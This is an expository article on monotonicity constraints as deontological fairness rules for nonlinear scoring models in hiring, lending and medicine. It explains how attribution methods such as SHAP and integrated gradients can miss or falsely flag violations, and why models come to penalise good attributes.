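# When explanations of nonlinear models contradict social norms: monotonicity, deontological constraints and decisions about people

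## Scores, explanations and the three ways they can disagree with a norm

Employers, lenders and universities use scoring models, which are programs that turn facts about a person into a number, to help decide who gets an interview, a loan or a place. Most people would say that some of those facts should never count against anyone. More work experience should not lower a job applicant's score, and paying a bill early should not lower a borrower's. Models trained on past data break such norms fairly easily, and the usual tools for explaining a model's scores don't reliably show whether a given model does.

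*Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints* (Wang and Gupta, 2020) gives the example of a model that scores a résumé by the candidate's years of experience. For candidates with many years of experience, the score falls as experience grows, because the model learned age discrimination from its training examples. The score also dips for candidates with little experience, but there the cause is overfitting, in which a model fits chance variation in the data as if it were a real pattern, and not prejudice. On either falling stretch of the curve, a candidate would have scored higher with less experience.

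### The model and the rule

A scoring model is a function, *f*, that takes facts about a person, called features, and returns a score. In a linear model, each feature has one fixed weight. If the score is 40 + 2 × years of experience, each year adds two points to anyone's score, and anyone who reads the formula can see that experience raises the score.

Nonlinear models depart from this through curves and interactions. A curve makes the value of a year depend on how many came before. With the score 40 + 4 × years − 0.1 × years², the eleventh year adds 1.9 points and the thirtieth takes 1.9 points away; the peak is at 20 years. An interaction makes the value of one feature depend on another. The textbook chapter *Feature Interaction* splits a two-feature prediction into a constant, a term for each feature, and an interaction term for whatever change is left after those separate effects. Take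 a score of

40 + 2 × years + 10 × licence + years × licence,

where "licence" is 1 for a candidate with a professional licence and 0 for anyone else. A year is worth two points without the licence and three with it. Had the last term been −3 × years × licence, each year would still earn two points for the unlicensed but would cost a licensed candidate one. So an interaction can penalise experience for some people only, and an average over all candidates may not show it.

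The norm itself has an exact form. Wang and Gupta write the model as *f*(*x*, *z*), where *z* is the feature the norm is about and *x* stands for all the others. The model is monotone in *z* if

$$f(x, z + d) \ge f(x, z) \quad \text{for every } x, \text{ every } z \text{ and every } d > 0.$$

Under this condition, raising any person's *z* by any amount while everything else stays the same must not lower the score. For a smooth model, this means the slope in *z* is never negative. Flat stretches are allowed, though a strict version of the rule forbids them. If a norm requires that the score not rise with *z*, the inequality is reversed. Chen (2023), in *Can I Trust the Explanations?*, uses the example of late payments: one more past-due balance should lower a credit score, so a model that predicts the probability of default should never predict a lower probability when the number of past-due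 balances rises. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, include the same idea among the rules of thumb that people bring to a lender's decision: all else equal, someone with a higher income should have a higher chance of getting the loan. Such rules are deontological because they govern how the model may treat each individual, whatever happens to group averages.

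Because the rule must hold in every case, a single pair of inputs that differ only in *z* proves a violation if the input with the higher *z* gets the lower score. The rule compares a person only with a copy of the same person who has a different *z*, not with a typical applicant or a reference population. Explanations are built differently, which causes much of the trouble.

### Attributions and how to compute them

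Nobody can tell how experience affects a model's output by inspecting a neural network or a sum of several hundred decision trees. Developers therefore compute a post-hoc explanation, an account of the model's output produced after training without changing the model. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) argue that a simple model is its own best explanation, while a complex one needs a separate "explanation model", which they define as any interpretable approximation of the original. Because the explanation model is an approximation, it can differ from the original on the point a reader cares about.

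The most common kind of post-hoc explanation is an attribution, which gives each feature a signed number as its share of one prediction. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) point out in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that people who blame an outcome on a cause implicitly compare that outcome with what would have happened without the cause. An attribution needs a similar comparison with a baseline, which can be a reference input, such as an average applicant, or a whole reference population. Below, *x* is the person's complete list of feature values and *x′* is the baseline's. The attributions in the methods below add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x′*), the gap between the person's score and the baseline's.

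One way to divide the gap comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 a rule for sharing a joint payoff or cost among players. With features as the players, the Shapley value of feature *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

*N* is the set of all features, and |*N*| is the number of features in it. *S* is any group of features that leaves out *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the score when only the features in *S* are "present". The term in square brackets is what feature *i* adds to the score when it joins *S*. The fraction in front is the proportion of all possible orderings of the features in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i* (an exclamation mark after a number means the product of all whole numbers up to that number). The formula gives the average of what *i* adds when the features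 are switched on one at a time, taken over every possible order.

What it means for a feature to be absent is left open, and a model cannot run on a blank. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, show that researchers have filled this gap in several incompatible ways. The simplest is baseline Shapley, in which an absent feature takes its baseline value:

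$$v(S) = f(x_S;\, x'_{N \setminus S}),$$

that is, the model's score for a made-up person with the applicant's own values for the features in *S* and the baseline's values for the rest.

In the licence model above, an applicant with ten years of experience and a licence scores 40 + 20 + 10 + 10 = 80. The baseline, a candidate with two years and no licence, scores 44, so there are 36 points to divide between experience and the licence. The two mixed candidates score 60 (ten years, no licence) and 56 (two years, licence).

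| Order of switching on | Years of experience adds | Licence adds |
|---|---|---|
| Years, then licence | 60 − 44 = 16 | 80 − 60 = 20 |
| Licence, then years | 80 − 56 = 24 | 56 − 44 = 12 |
| Average (baseline Shapley) | 20 | 16 |

The shares are 20 and 16, which add up to 36. Each feature contributes more when it is changed second, because the interaction term adds to the score only when both have changed. Averaging over the orders splits that extra amount evenly between them.

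Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, divides the same gap by a different route. It moves from the baseline to the person in a straight line, changing all features at once, and adds up the model's slopes on the way:

$$IG_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

The number α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the person. The fraction inside the integral is the slope: how fast the score changes at that point on the line if feature *i* alone moves. The integral averages this slope, and the factor in front multiplies it by the distance that feature *i* has travelled. In the licence model, the slope for years rises from 2 to 3 along the line, so it averages 2.5, and eight years' difference makes 20 points. The slope for the licence rises from 12 to 20, averages 16, and makes 16 points. (The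 calculation passes through candidates with half a licence, which does not trouble the mathematics.)

The two methods agree here because the interaction is a plain product, but they can disagree on other functions. In an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, the score is the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated gradients assigns the whole change to the first number, because it is the smaller one all along the line from the baseline to the input. Averaging over orders assigns half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer somewhat subjective. Integrated gradients also needs a model with slopes, so it does not apply to tree ensembles, whose scores change in steps.

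The baseline matters at least as much as the method. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) consider a score equal to the product of two features, both 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients attributes 0.5 to each feature. With a baseline of (1, 0), it attributes 0 to the first and 1 to the second, although the model and prediction are the same. Each answer is correct for its own baseline. They conclude that no attribution method is free of such assumptions, and that a list of attributions means little unless the reader knows which assumptions were made.

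Most people meet Shapley values through SHAP, the method and software of Lundberg and Lee. SHAP starts from the model's average prediction, reveals the person's features one at a time, credits each feature with the resulting change in the expected prediction, and averages these credits over all orders. With many features, the exact calculation takes too long, so the software approximates it or, for tree models, uses the structure of the trees. SHAP can refer to different quantities, depending on how absent features are handled. Some versions fill them in from a reference population regardless of what else is known about the person, while others, conditional Shapley among them, average over people who share the known values.

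Instead of using Shapley's averaging, LIME, introduced by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) in *Why Should I Trust You?*, generates many altered copies of the person's data and scores each with the model. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, with the closest copies counting most. The weights of that linear model are the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that if the original model is highly nonlinear even very close to the person's data, there may be no faithful explanation of this kind.

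### Three cases

A model and its explanation can disagree with a monotonicity norm in three ways. The model can violate the norm and the explanation can show it. The model can also satisfy the norm while the explanation suggests a violation (a false alarm), or violate the norm without the explanation showing it (a missed violation). All three occur in a bladder cancer model, where the clinical norm is that worse disease should never lower a patient's predicted risk of recurrence.

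Abbas, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk*, trained the model on data from a British trial, then tested it by raising each patient's tumour stage one level and leaving everything else unchanged. The predicted risk fell in 74.3 per cent of these tests. Signed SHAP values also showed this violation. Across patients, the correlation between tumour stage and its attribution was −0.85, so higher stages tended to have attributions that lowered the predicted risk more.

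The same case can arise in lending. Freiesleben and colleagues imagine a LIME explanation in which asking for a larger loan raises the applicant's chance of approval, which would strike most applicants as backwards. They caution that, even if this intuition is right, the conflict shows only that the model's estimates are off somewhere near this applicant, not that refusing this applicant was a mistake.

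Sundararajan and Najmi illustrate a false alarm with a model whose score is 100*x* + *y*. Raising *y* always raises the score, so the model is monotone. Yet with a certain mix of people in the data, conditional Shapley gives *y* a positive attribution for someone who has *x* but lacks *y*, and a negative one for someone who has both. A reader of those two explanations would reasonably conclude that having *y* lowers the score. In the cancer study, Abbas and colleagues retrained their model under monotonicity constraints, which make violations impossible. The direct test found none, but 10.8 per cent of the SHAP checks on age still pointed the wrong way. A developer who relied on those checks would have tried to fix a violation that did not exist.

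Missed violations are probably the more dangerous error, because nobody looks for a fault that the explanation hides. The curved résumé score from earlier can produce one. A candidate with 30 years of experience scores 70, ten points below a candidate with 20 years. The baseline for the explanation is a candidate with five years, who scores 57.5. Experience is the only feature, so any method whose attributions add up to the difference in scores must give it +12.5. This is arithmetically correct, but the candidate learns only that experience helped, not that ten fewer years would have earned a higher score.

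Changing the reference population can hide or expose a violation in the same way. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) gives the example of a score *x*₁ − *x*₂² and a person whose second feature is 4. Raising that feature lowers the score at a rate of eight points per unit. If other people's values are spread evenly between 2 and 5, the Shapley value of the second feature is −3, which at least suggests the penalty. If they are spread evenly between 2 and 8, it is +12, even though the model and the person are the same.

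People also miss violations because of how they display attributions. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026), an engineering study of ground movement in earthquakes, checked models against physical rules that were also monotone. The feature responsible for one violation came last in the SHAP ranking for that prediction, where an engineer would be unlikely to look. For another feature, a plot of SHAP values against the strength of shaking did show a sharp drop where the values should have risen. Abbas and colleagues similarly found the cancer model's inversion in the signed values, but tumour stage was not in the top ten of the importance chart, which ranks features by the size of their attributions and ignores the sign.

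## Social norms written as monotonicity rules

To check a model against a norm, someone must first write the norm as a condition on the model's scores. Wang and Gupta do this for two norms. "Do not penalize good attributes" covers features that a responsible model may reward but should never count against anyone, such as grades or work experience. "Favor the less fortunate" covers features that show who is worse off, such as a school's poverty level, and requires the model to prefer the worse off when all other relevant features are equal.

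### From a norm to a rule

A developer can turn both norms into monotonicity rules by picking a feature for each and deciding in which direction it should affect the score. An admissions model's score must not fall as the grade rises, and a scholarship model's score must not rise as family income rises. If a feature consists of unordered categories, the developer can turn each category into a yes-or-no feature with its own direction. Wang and Gupta accept that the method does not directly apply to addresses, photographs and voice recordings, which have no order.

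The monotonicity rule is weaker than the second norm. It allows the score to stay flat as income changes, so a scholarship model that ignores income passes, even though it doesn't favour poorer applicants. The strict version of the rule, which requires the score to fall as income rises, comes closer to "favor", but a drop of a thousandth of a point would satisfy it. The first norm doesn't have this problem, because a model that ignores grades doesn't penalise them.

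Wang and Gupta's examples come from several areas of life:

| Decision | Feature | Rule, all else equal |
|---|---|---|
| Parking fine | Length of illegal parking | Longer parking must not bring a smaller fine |
| Speeding fine | Speed above the limit | A higher speed must not bring a smaller fine |
| Criminal penalty | Juvenile or adult | A juvenile must not get a harsher penalty than an adult |
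| Criminal penalty | Earlier offences | A first offender must not get a harsher penalty than a repeat offender |
| Babysitter's pay | Hours worked | More hours must not bring less pay |
| Restaurant tip | Price of the meal | A dearer meal must not bring a smaller tip |
| Organ transplant | Severity of illness | A sicker patient must not get a lower priority |
| Emergency room | Time spent waiting | A longer wait must not lower a patient's priority |

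The pay rule prohibits only less pay for more of the same work, which Wang and Gupta say people generally find unfair. It allows a babysitter to get $60 for three hours and $60 for four, because the total has not fallen. The tipping rule holds only where people tip as Americans do. In the two medical rules, the "less fortunate" are patients in greater need or at the back of a queue. The United States already gives sicker patients a higher score for transplants, and first come, first served is familiar well outside medicine.

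### Individuals and averages

Wang and Gupta call these rules deontological. Deontologists hold that some constraints limit what we may do to people even in pursuit of good ends (McNaughton and Rawling, 2011, *Deontological ethics*). Consequentialists judge actions by their results, and most research on fair machine learning is consequentialist because it compares average results between groups.

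A policy can look fair on average while treating individuals unfairly. Suppose a national agency wants to fund poorer schools at least as often as richer ones. In one state, it funds 54 of 90 poorer schools (60 per cent) and 7 of 10 richer ones (70 per cent). In another, it funds 2 of 10 poorer schools (20 per cent) and 27 of 90 richer ones (30 per cent). Nationally, it funds 56 per cent of poorer schools and only 34 per cent of richer ones, so it seems to have met its goal easily. Yet in both states richer schools had a better chance of funding. If state and wealth are the only features, a monotonicity rule on wealth forbids this, because it compares schools within the same state. Wang and Gupta prove some links between such rules and group averages, but the rule itself is not defined in terms of averages.

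The difference matters most for unusual people, who barely affect an average. *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* (2026) argues, for a related idea of fairness, that a guarantee that holds in expectation can overlook unfair treatment concentrated among rarely seen cases. In *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility*, Tan (2026) takes the strictest position, treating monotonicity as a "normative commitment" for risk scores in regulated lending and any model that breaks it as inadmissible, however accurate.

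A rule is not necessarily deontological, since some consequentialists also judge acts by rules, which they choose for their results (*Deontological Ethics*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). In *Monotonicity for AI ethics and society*, Chen and Zhang (2023) give both deontological and consequentialist reasons for a related family of rules, which rank two features against each other. They would count recent missed payments more heavily than old ones "for fairness' sake", even if the data pointed the other way, because people deserve forgiveness. They would also never punish a misdemeanour more than a felony, partly because an offender might otherwise choose the felony. This second reason is about incentives, so a consequentialist could fully accept it.

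### Rules that other reasons can outweigh

A monotonicity rule allows no exceptions, yet a candidate with more experience may still lose to one with less. Wang and Gupta connect their rules with the "prima facie duties" of the British philosopher W. D. Ross, which help explain how both can be true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010), a prima facie duty is a consideration that counts for or against an act but doesn't by itself settle what to do. Suppose you have promised to meet a friend for coffee, and on the way you come upon an accident whose victims you could save. The promise still counts in favour of going to the café, but saving the victims counts for more, so you ought to save them.

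A monotone model has a similar structure. Take an emergency room that computes a patient's priority as

10 × severity + 2 × hours waited,

with severity on a scale from 1 to 5. A patient with severity 2 who has waited four hours scores 28, and a new arrival with severity 4 scores 40 and goes first. The four hours counted in the first patient's favour, since without them the score would have been 20, but severity outweighed them. "All else equal" in the rule therefore doesn't mean that all else is ever equal between two real patients. It isolates what one feature contributes.

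Monotonicity rules differ from Ross's theory in how the weights are set. Ross thought that no general rule determines how much each duty weighs, and left the weighing to judgement in each case. John Rawls objected that a theory without such a rule is "but half a conception". Monotonicity rules have the same gap, since they fix only the direction in which each feature counts, not how much it counts. In a trained model the amounts are learned from data, and weights that predict well may still be morally wrong.

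Monotonicity rules also make exceptions harder. Many deontologists let a constraint give way to avert a catastrophe, and some defend what Rawling calls threshold constraints in *Deontology*, which bind only up to a certain point. A model trained under a monotonicity constraint has no such threshold. Only other features in the model can outweigh a given feature, so if the data leave out something important, a person has to overrule the score.

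### Other ideas of individual fairness

The best-known rule about individuals is to treat similar people similarly. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, put it as a limit on how fast results may change. For any two people *u* and *v*,

$$|f(u) - f(v)| \le D(u, v),$$

where *D* measures how different the two are for the task at hand. (This is called a Lipschitz condition.) The limit applies to the size of a difference in scores and has nothing to do with its direction. Take the curved résumé score from earlier, 40 + 4 × years − 0.1 × years². Over a career of up to 40 years its slope stays between +4 and −4. If *D* allows four points for each year's difference, the curve passes, although every year after the twentieth lowers the score. The reverse can happen too. A score that jumps from 40 to 90 at the tenth year of experience is monotone, but two candidates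 a year apart can end up 50 points apart.

Monotonicity also takes less work to specify than the distance *D*. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) notes that supplying *D* is not a simple task for policymakers, and *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) says that writing down a suitable distance may be completely infeasible for a large population. A monotonicity rule needs only an order on one feature, but it doesn't determine how to compare two applicants when one has better grades and the other has more experience.

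*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines a decision about a person as fair if it would be the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group. Like the similarity rule, this criterion requires equal treatment, whereas a monotonicity rule permits unequal treatment in one direction. The comparison can also involve changes to more than one attribute, because anything that group membership causes may change with it. If the poor count as a demographic group, a model that gives poorer applicants an advantage solely because they are poor violates counterfactual fairness but satisfies "favor the less fortunate".

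Meritocratic fairness sounds closest to "do not penalize good attributes". In *Fairness in Learning*, Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016) require that a learning algorithm never favour a worse applicant over a better one, even while it is still uncertain who is better. "Better" means having a higher expected outcome, and the outcome may itself be biased. Suppose managers have rated employees with 30 years of experience below those with 20 because they were older, and the employer treats these ratings as the outcome. Meritocratic fairness then forbids scoring a candidate with 30 years of experience above one with 20, but a monotonicity rule forbids scoring that candidate lower, so only a tie satisfies both.

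### The argument from resentment

Cole and Williamson (2019), in *Avoiding Resentment Via Monotonic Fairness*, reached a similar rule independently. They start from two complaints a person could make about a score. Class resentment is the complaint that the person would have scored higher as a member of another demographic group with the same qualifications. Score resentment is the complaint that someone with objectively worse qualifications, and otherwise the same, got a better score. A model is "monotonically fair" if no possible individual has either complaint. To build one, a developer leaves the protected attribute out of the inputs and makes the score monotone in every feature that has a better and a worse direction. Other features stay unconstrained.

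Their artificial example shows how pursuing group fairness can produce the second complaint. Applicants have a single qualification that predicts success, and its values vary more in the majority than in the minority. A model that picked the most promising applicants gave the majority 2.58 times the minority's odds of acceptance. Adding a penalty for unequal acceptance rates cut this ratio to 1.13, but everyone with a qualification between 0.9 and 4.0 now had a lower chance than someone at 0.9. With a monotonicity constraint as well, the ratio was 1.11 and a higher qualification never lowered an applicant's chance.

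Resentment in this sense is a property of the score and doesn't depend on anyone's feelings. That makes it easy to check but weakens the moral argument, because a complaint that meets the definition may still be unjustified. Cole and Williamson grant that there may be good reasons for treating groups differently. Their theory also conflicts with Wang and Gupta's second norm. If poverty is a protected attribute, a model that favours poor applicants gives every richer applicant grounds for class resentment.

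Later work has taken up the idea mostly under other names. *Monotone Individual Fairness* (Bechavod, 2024) uses "monotone" in a different sense, to describe how to combine reports from several human auditors who look for unfair treatment of similar people. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the idea. It tests language models from 2024 and 2025 against the axiom that a candidate who has all of another's relevant qualifications and at least one more must rank strictly higher. When the résumés differed by one qualification, Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better candidate in about nine pairs out of ten and GPT-4o-mini in little more than half. For the median model, 93 per cent of the failures were refusals to choose, which break the strict axiom but not an ordinary monotonicity rule, since that allows ties.

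*Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of four language models, found that all four chose the stronger résumé more often when it came second. Two of them chose the weaker résumé more than half the time when the stronger one came first. An extra qualification may still have helped a candidate in either position, so this need not violate monotonicity. But the order of the résumés, which no employer would list as a legitimate consideration, outweighed the qualification.

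### Objections to the translation

Some attributes are good only up to a point. Employers turn down overqualified applicants, for example, which Cole and Williamson count as score resentment. If further experience just stops being useful, the rule causes no difficulty, since the score can level off. If the employer believes that overqualified people soon leave, the model could use how long applicants stayed in earlier jobs, and the rule on experience could stand. If more of a feature really is worse beyond a certain point, the rule is wrong for that feature. Other features have no fixed direction, such as the trend in a borrower's debts and the time since the last breach of a limit. Tan leaves these out of the score and accepts that this loses some predictive value.

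A monotonicity rule that holds "all else fixed" can constrain a model's scores for people who couldn't exist, such as a 25-year-old with 20 years of work experience. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) raises a related difficulty for counterfactual fairness, because anyone applying the definition must first choose which imagined worlds count. Constraining impossible cases does little harm in itself, because nobody receives those scores. The more serious problem is that real people can lose points even when the rule holds. Suppose a model adds two points for each year of experience and subtracts three for each year of age. It is monotone in experience, but anyone who works for another year also gets a year older, and so loses a point. Wang and Gupta say that their method is completely effective only if developers identify and constrain all the relevant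 features. In this example, developers would also have to constrain age or remove it.

A measure of merit can also reflect earlier disadvantage. Schools in wealthy, mostly white neighbourhoods in the United States tend to have more money, and Cole and Williamson note that their pupils' better results don't necessarily carry over to university. A rule that high grades must never count against anyone protects this head start along with everything else that grades reflect, though it doesn't require the model to give grades any weight. A developer who wants grades to count can keep the rule and change the feature. *Group Meritocratic Fairness in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2022) ranks candidates relative to their own group, so a pupil near the top of a poor group can come ahead of one in the middle of a rich group who has a higher raw score. This works only if disadvantage left the order within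 each group intact, which is a substantial assumption. *"Patriarchy Hurts Men Too." Does Your Model Agree?* (2024) proves that certain fairness assumptions hold only if the process that introduced the bias, or the one that removes it, is monotonic. Ranking within groups also brings back class resentment, since two people with the same grade can get different scores.

People also disagree about which direction is fair. Cole and Williamson gave a direction to seven of the 58 attributes in a German credit dataset, and say they chose these "intuitively". They treated longer employment as good, but elsewhere in the paper they use years in the current position as an example of a feature they would rather not judge. Both choices are defensible, but a lender and a borrower could easily make different ones. Cole and Williamson suggest asking fair-minded experts which of two people should get the better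 result, and training the model to agree with them. Writing the rule down at least shows others which direction the developer chose. If the developer leaves the feature unconstrained, the model learns the direction from past data, and probably nobody examines it.

Finally, two rules can conflict if they point in opposite directions on the same feature. Rules on different features can always be satisfied together, if only by a constant score. Suppose a university uses one score to award student loans. One norm favors high income as a good attribute in a borrower, and the other favors low income because it marks the less fortunate. A score that may neither fall nor rise with income cannot depend on income. The university would do better to score ability to repay and need separately, and then decide openly how to combine the two scores. Rawls's objection applies to that decision, because neither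 norm determines how much need should count against the risk of default.

### One emergency room, two rules

In the earlier emergency room example, a monotonicity rule is right for waiting time. An extra hour of waiting never weakens a patient's claim to be seen, whether it is the second hour or the tenth. But a model trained on past records to predict urgency could learn the opposite. Nurses call urgent cases quickly, so the patients with long waits in the records would mostly be mild cases, and the model could treat a long wait as a sign that little is wrong. This prediction might be accurate, but using it to set priorities would move patients further back the longer they waited. The rule prevents this, and an urgent new arrival can still go first.

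Now suppose the developer also wants sicker patients to come first, and writes this as a rule that higher blood pressure must never lower a patient's priority. Take three patients who are alike in every other recorded feature, with systolic pressures (the upper figure in a reading) of 70, 120 and 220. A reading of 120 is normal, while 70 and 220 can both be emergencies. Under the rule, the patient at 70, who may be in shock, can never rank above the patient at 120. If the developer reverses the rule, the patient at 220 can never rank above the patient at 120. If the developer imposes both rules, blood pressure can no longer affect the score.

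The norm that being sicker should never lower a patient's priority was sound, but blood pressure does not rise steadily with sickness. The developer can replace blood pressure with two features, the distance below a safe range and the distance above it, and require that a patient's priority never fall as either distance grows. These rules also cover impossible cases in which a patient is both below and above the range, but this does no harm.

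## How nonlinear models come to penalise good attributes, and what prevention costs

An emergency room model that treats a long wait as a sign of a mild case reflects a real pattern in past records. Most models that penalise good attributes come to do so in a similar way, without anyone intending it. The causes differ, and the differences matter because more data would correct the problem in some cases and reinforce it in others.

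### Too few examples

Wang and Gupta trained models on records of 27,234 American law students to predict who would pass the bar exam from two features, undergraduate grade average and score on the law school admission test (LSAT). A school might use such predictions to award places or scholarships. A two-layer neural network penalised some students for higher grades and some for higher LSAT scores. Among students with an LSAT score of 15, it rated a grade average of 2.7 above one of 3.5. Among students with a grade average of 2.5, it rated an LSAT score of 10 above one of 15. Gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, had the same fault. An additive model, which sums a separate curve for each feature and is about as simple as a nonlinear model can be, also had it in its treatment of grades.

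The training data covered 19,064 students and only two features, but some combinations of grade and test score are rare. For those combinations, a flexible model fits the few students who happen to be in the data. Wang and Gupta add that clean data could also lead a model to penalise higher grades. If one large university gave every student a 2.7, that grade would not distinguish its strong graduates from its weak ones, and the strong students could lift the results at 2.7 above those at slightly higher grades.

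Test accuracy did not reveal any of this. About 94.86 per cent of the students passed, so predicting a pass for everyone would have been roughly as accurate as any of the trained models, which scored between 94.80 and 94.97 per cent.

Chen and Zhang used simulations to find out when data violate a rule that the underlying process obeys. They took a curve that always rises but flattens out, added random noise, drew 10,000 cases, and checked whether the average outcome rose at every step from 0 to 4. They repeated this 1,000 times for each setting. Raising the noise from 0.1 to 0.4 increased the share of runs with a violation from 0.7 to 24.9 per cent. Making high values of the feature rarer increased the share from 3.4 to 29.8 per cent, and flattening the curve increased it from 1.8 to 21.6 per cent. These violations appear in the averages that a model would learn from, before any model is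 fitted.

Features such as the number of late payments or criminal charges tend to meet all these conditions. Most people have none, and a fourth late payment or charge probably adds less to the risk than the first. In Chen and Zhang's data on 7,214 defendants in Florida, the share who reoffended dropped sharply between two and three juvenile misdemeanour charges, a range with few defendants.

### Labels that record past judgements

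The other fault in Wang and Gupta's résumé model was that the score fell for very experienced candidates, because the training labels contained age discrimination. More ratings of the same kind would only let the model estimate that prejudice more precisely. Test accuracy is also misleading, because the test labels come from the same raters and a constrained model that departs from their prejudice looks less accurate.

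Labels can also measure something other than what the norm is about. Wang and Gupta's third dataset covers 619,327 projects from DonorsChoose.org, a website where American teachers ask the public to pay for classroom projects. The site labelled 5.91 per cent of them "exciting", partly according to whether donors had funded them in full. The label therefore reflects what donors liked, which may not match what schools needed.

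An additive model with two features, the school's poverty level and the number of students reached, gave lower scores to schools at poverty level 2 than to the richer schools at level 1 in every quarter of the range of students reached. It also scored projects for 30 to 100 students above projects for more than 100. If the site used these scores to decide which projects to show, poorer schools could lose donors, and the next round of data would make their projects look even less exciting.

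### Treatment that hides a risk

In the mid-1990s, researchers in the United States tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, reports that one of the systems produced readable rules, including one that assigned a lower risk of dying to patients with a history of asthma. This was the same error as in the bladder cancer model, which also treated an indication of worse health as reassuring.

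The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the care worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that relied on the prediction would have sent asthmatics home without the care that made them look safe.

Neural networks were the most accurate models in the study. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard linear method. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) The researchers still judged the networks too risky for real patients. The rules had picked up the asthma pattern, so the networks surely had too, and nobody could tell what else they had learned. The researchers chose logistic regression, although it had also learned that asthma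 lowers risk. Nonlinearity therefore didn't cause this error, but it would have made the error harder to find. In the linear model, the error was a single weight with the wrong sign, which was easy to change.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model with a few interactions to data from 14,199 of the study's patients. It had an AUC of 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression, and again asthma lowered the predicted risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspect that early, aggressive care explains those effects as well. The predicted risk also dropped above age 100, but they attribute this to mild overfitting, since very few patients were 95 or older. Data from more patients would probably remove the drop at 100, but would not remove the asthma effect as long as hospitals kept treating asthmatics the same way.

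Caruana and colleagues propose deleting the asthma term or redrawing it by hand so that asthma raises the risk. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), which presents a tool for such edits, gives asthmatics an average risk and describes this as conservative, because their true risk may be higher. A monotonicity constraint would generally have the same result. In the best fit to the data, asthma lowers the predicted risk, so a model constrained not to lower it will give asthma no effect. Caruana and colleagues say that asthmatics have a much higher risk if they stay out of hospital, but a constraint cannot recover that higher risk from records in which nearly all asthmatics received intensive care.

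Something similar may happen in lending. Wang and Gupta used data on 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan. An additive model predicted default from customers' marital status and how many months behind they were on their bills in April 2005. It predicted fewer defaults among people five to six months overdue than among people two to three months overdue. Wang and Gupta attribute this to noise, because only 122 people in the training data were three or more months behind.

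Chen and Ye (2022), in *Monotonic Neural Additive Models*, examined the same customers' repayment status in September. The default rate rose with payment delays of up to three months, then fell at four. They suggest two other explanations. Lenders often sell old debts to collection agencies, which use aggressive methods to get the money. And people with bad records struggle to get credit at all, so the few who appear in the data may be unusual. The dataset has no information on either point, so it cannot show which explanation is right. Data on more customers would solve the problem if the cause is noise, but if the cause is debt collection, it would confirm the pattern, and the model would go on giving people better scores for falling further behind.

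### Features that move together

Suppose that each student in the training data has the same grade in two courses, *a* and *b*. The formulas 2*a*, *a* + *b* and 5*a* − 3*b* then give the same score for any one of these students, so they are equally accurate on the training data. But 5*a* − 3*b* subtracts three points for each extra point in course *b*, which changes the score of a new student whose two grades differ.

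The same thing happens with curves. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, consider a case where some curve of one feature, *h*ᵢ, nearly equals a sum of curves of the other features. For any number Δ,

$$\sum_d f_d(x_d) \approx f_i(x_i) + \Delta h_i(x_i) + \sum_{j \ne i}\bigl[f_j(x_j) - \Delta h_j(x_j)\bigr].$$

The developer can add any multiple of *h*ᵢ to one feature's curve and subtract the matching amounts from the others, and the predictions hardly change. A large enough multiple turns a rising curve into a falling one. Features in real data seldom match perfectly, but when they nearly do, small chance differences in the sample or the training run can determine whether a curve rises or falls.

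Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, try to prevent such self-cancelling curves by penalising correlation between the features' contributions. In one test, the outcome depended only on the first of two features. When the two features were identical, a model trained without the penalty used both, while a model trained with it used only one, sometimes the wrong one. When their correlation was 0.9, the model trained with the penalty usually used only the right one. The penalty makes a model easier to read, but it can't replace a monotonicity constraint because it doesn't prescribe a direction for any feature.

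Zhang and colleagues give an example in which correlation can hide a penalty. The outcome is the smaller of two features, minus a tenth of each. Increasing the first feature by one raises the outcome by 0.9 while that feature is the smaller, but lowers it by 0.1 once it is the larger. If the features have a correlation of 0.9, they mostly rise together and the outcome rises with them, so the penalty for raising only the larger one is hard to see in the data.

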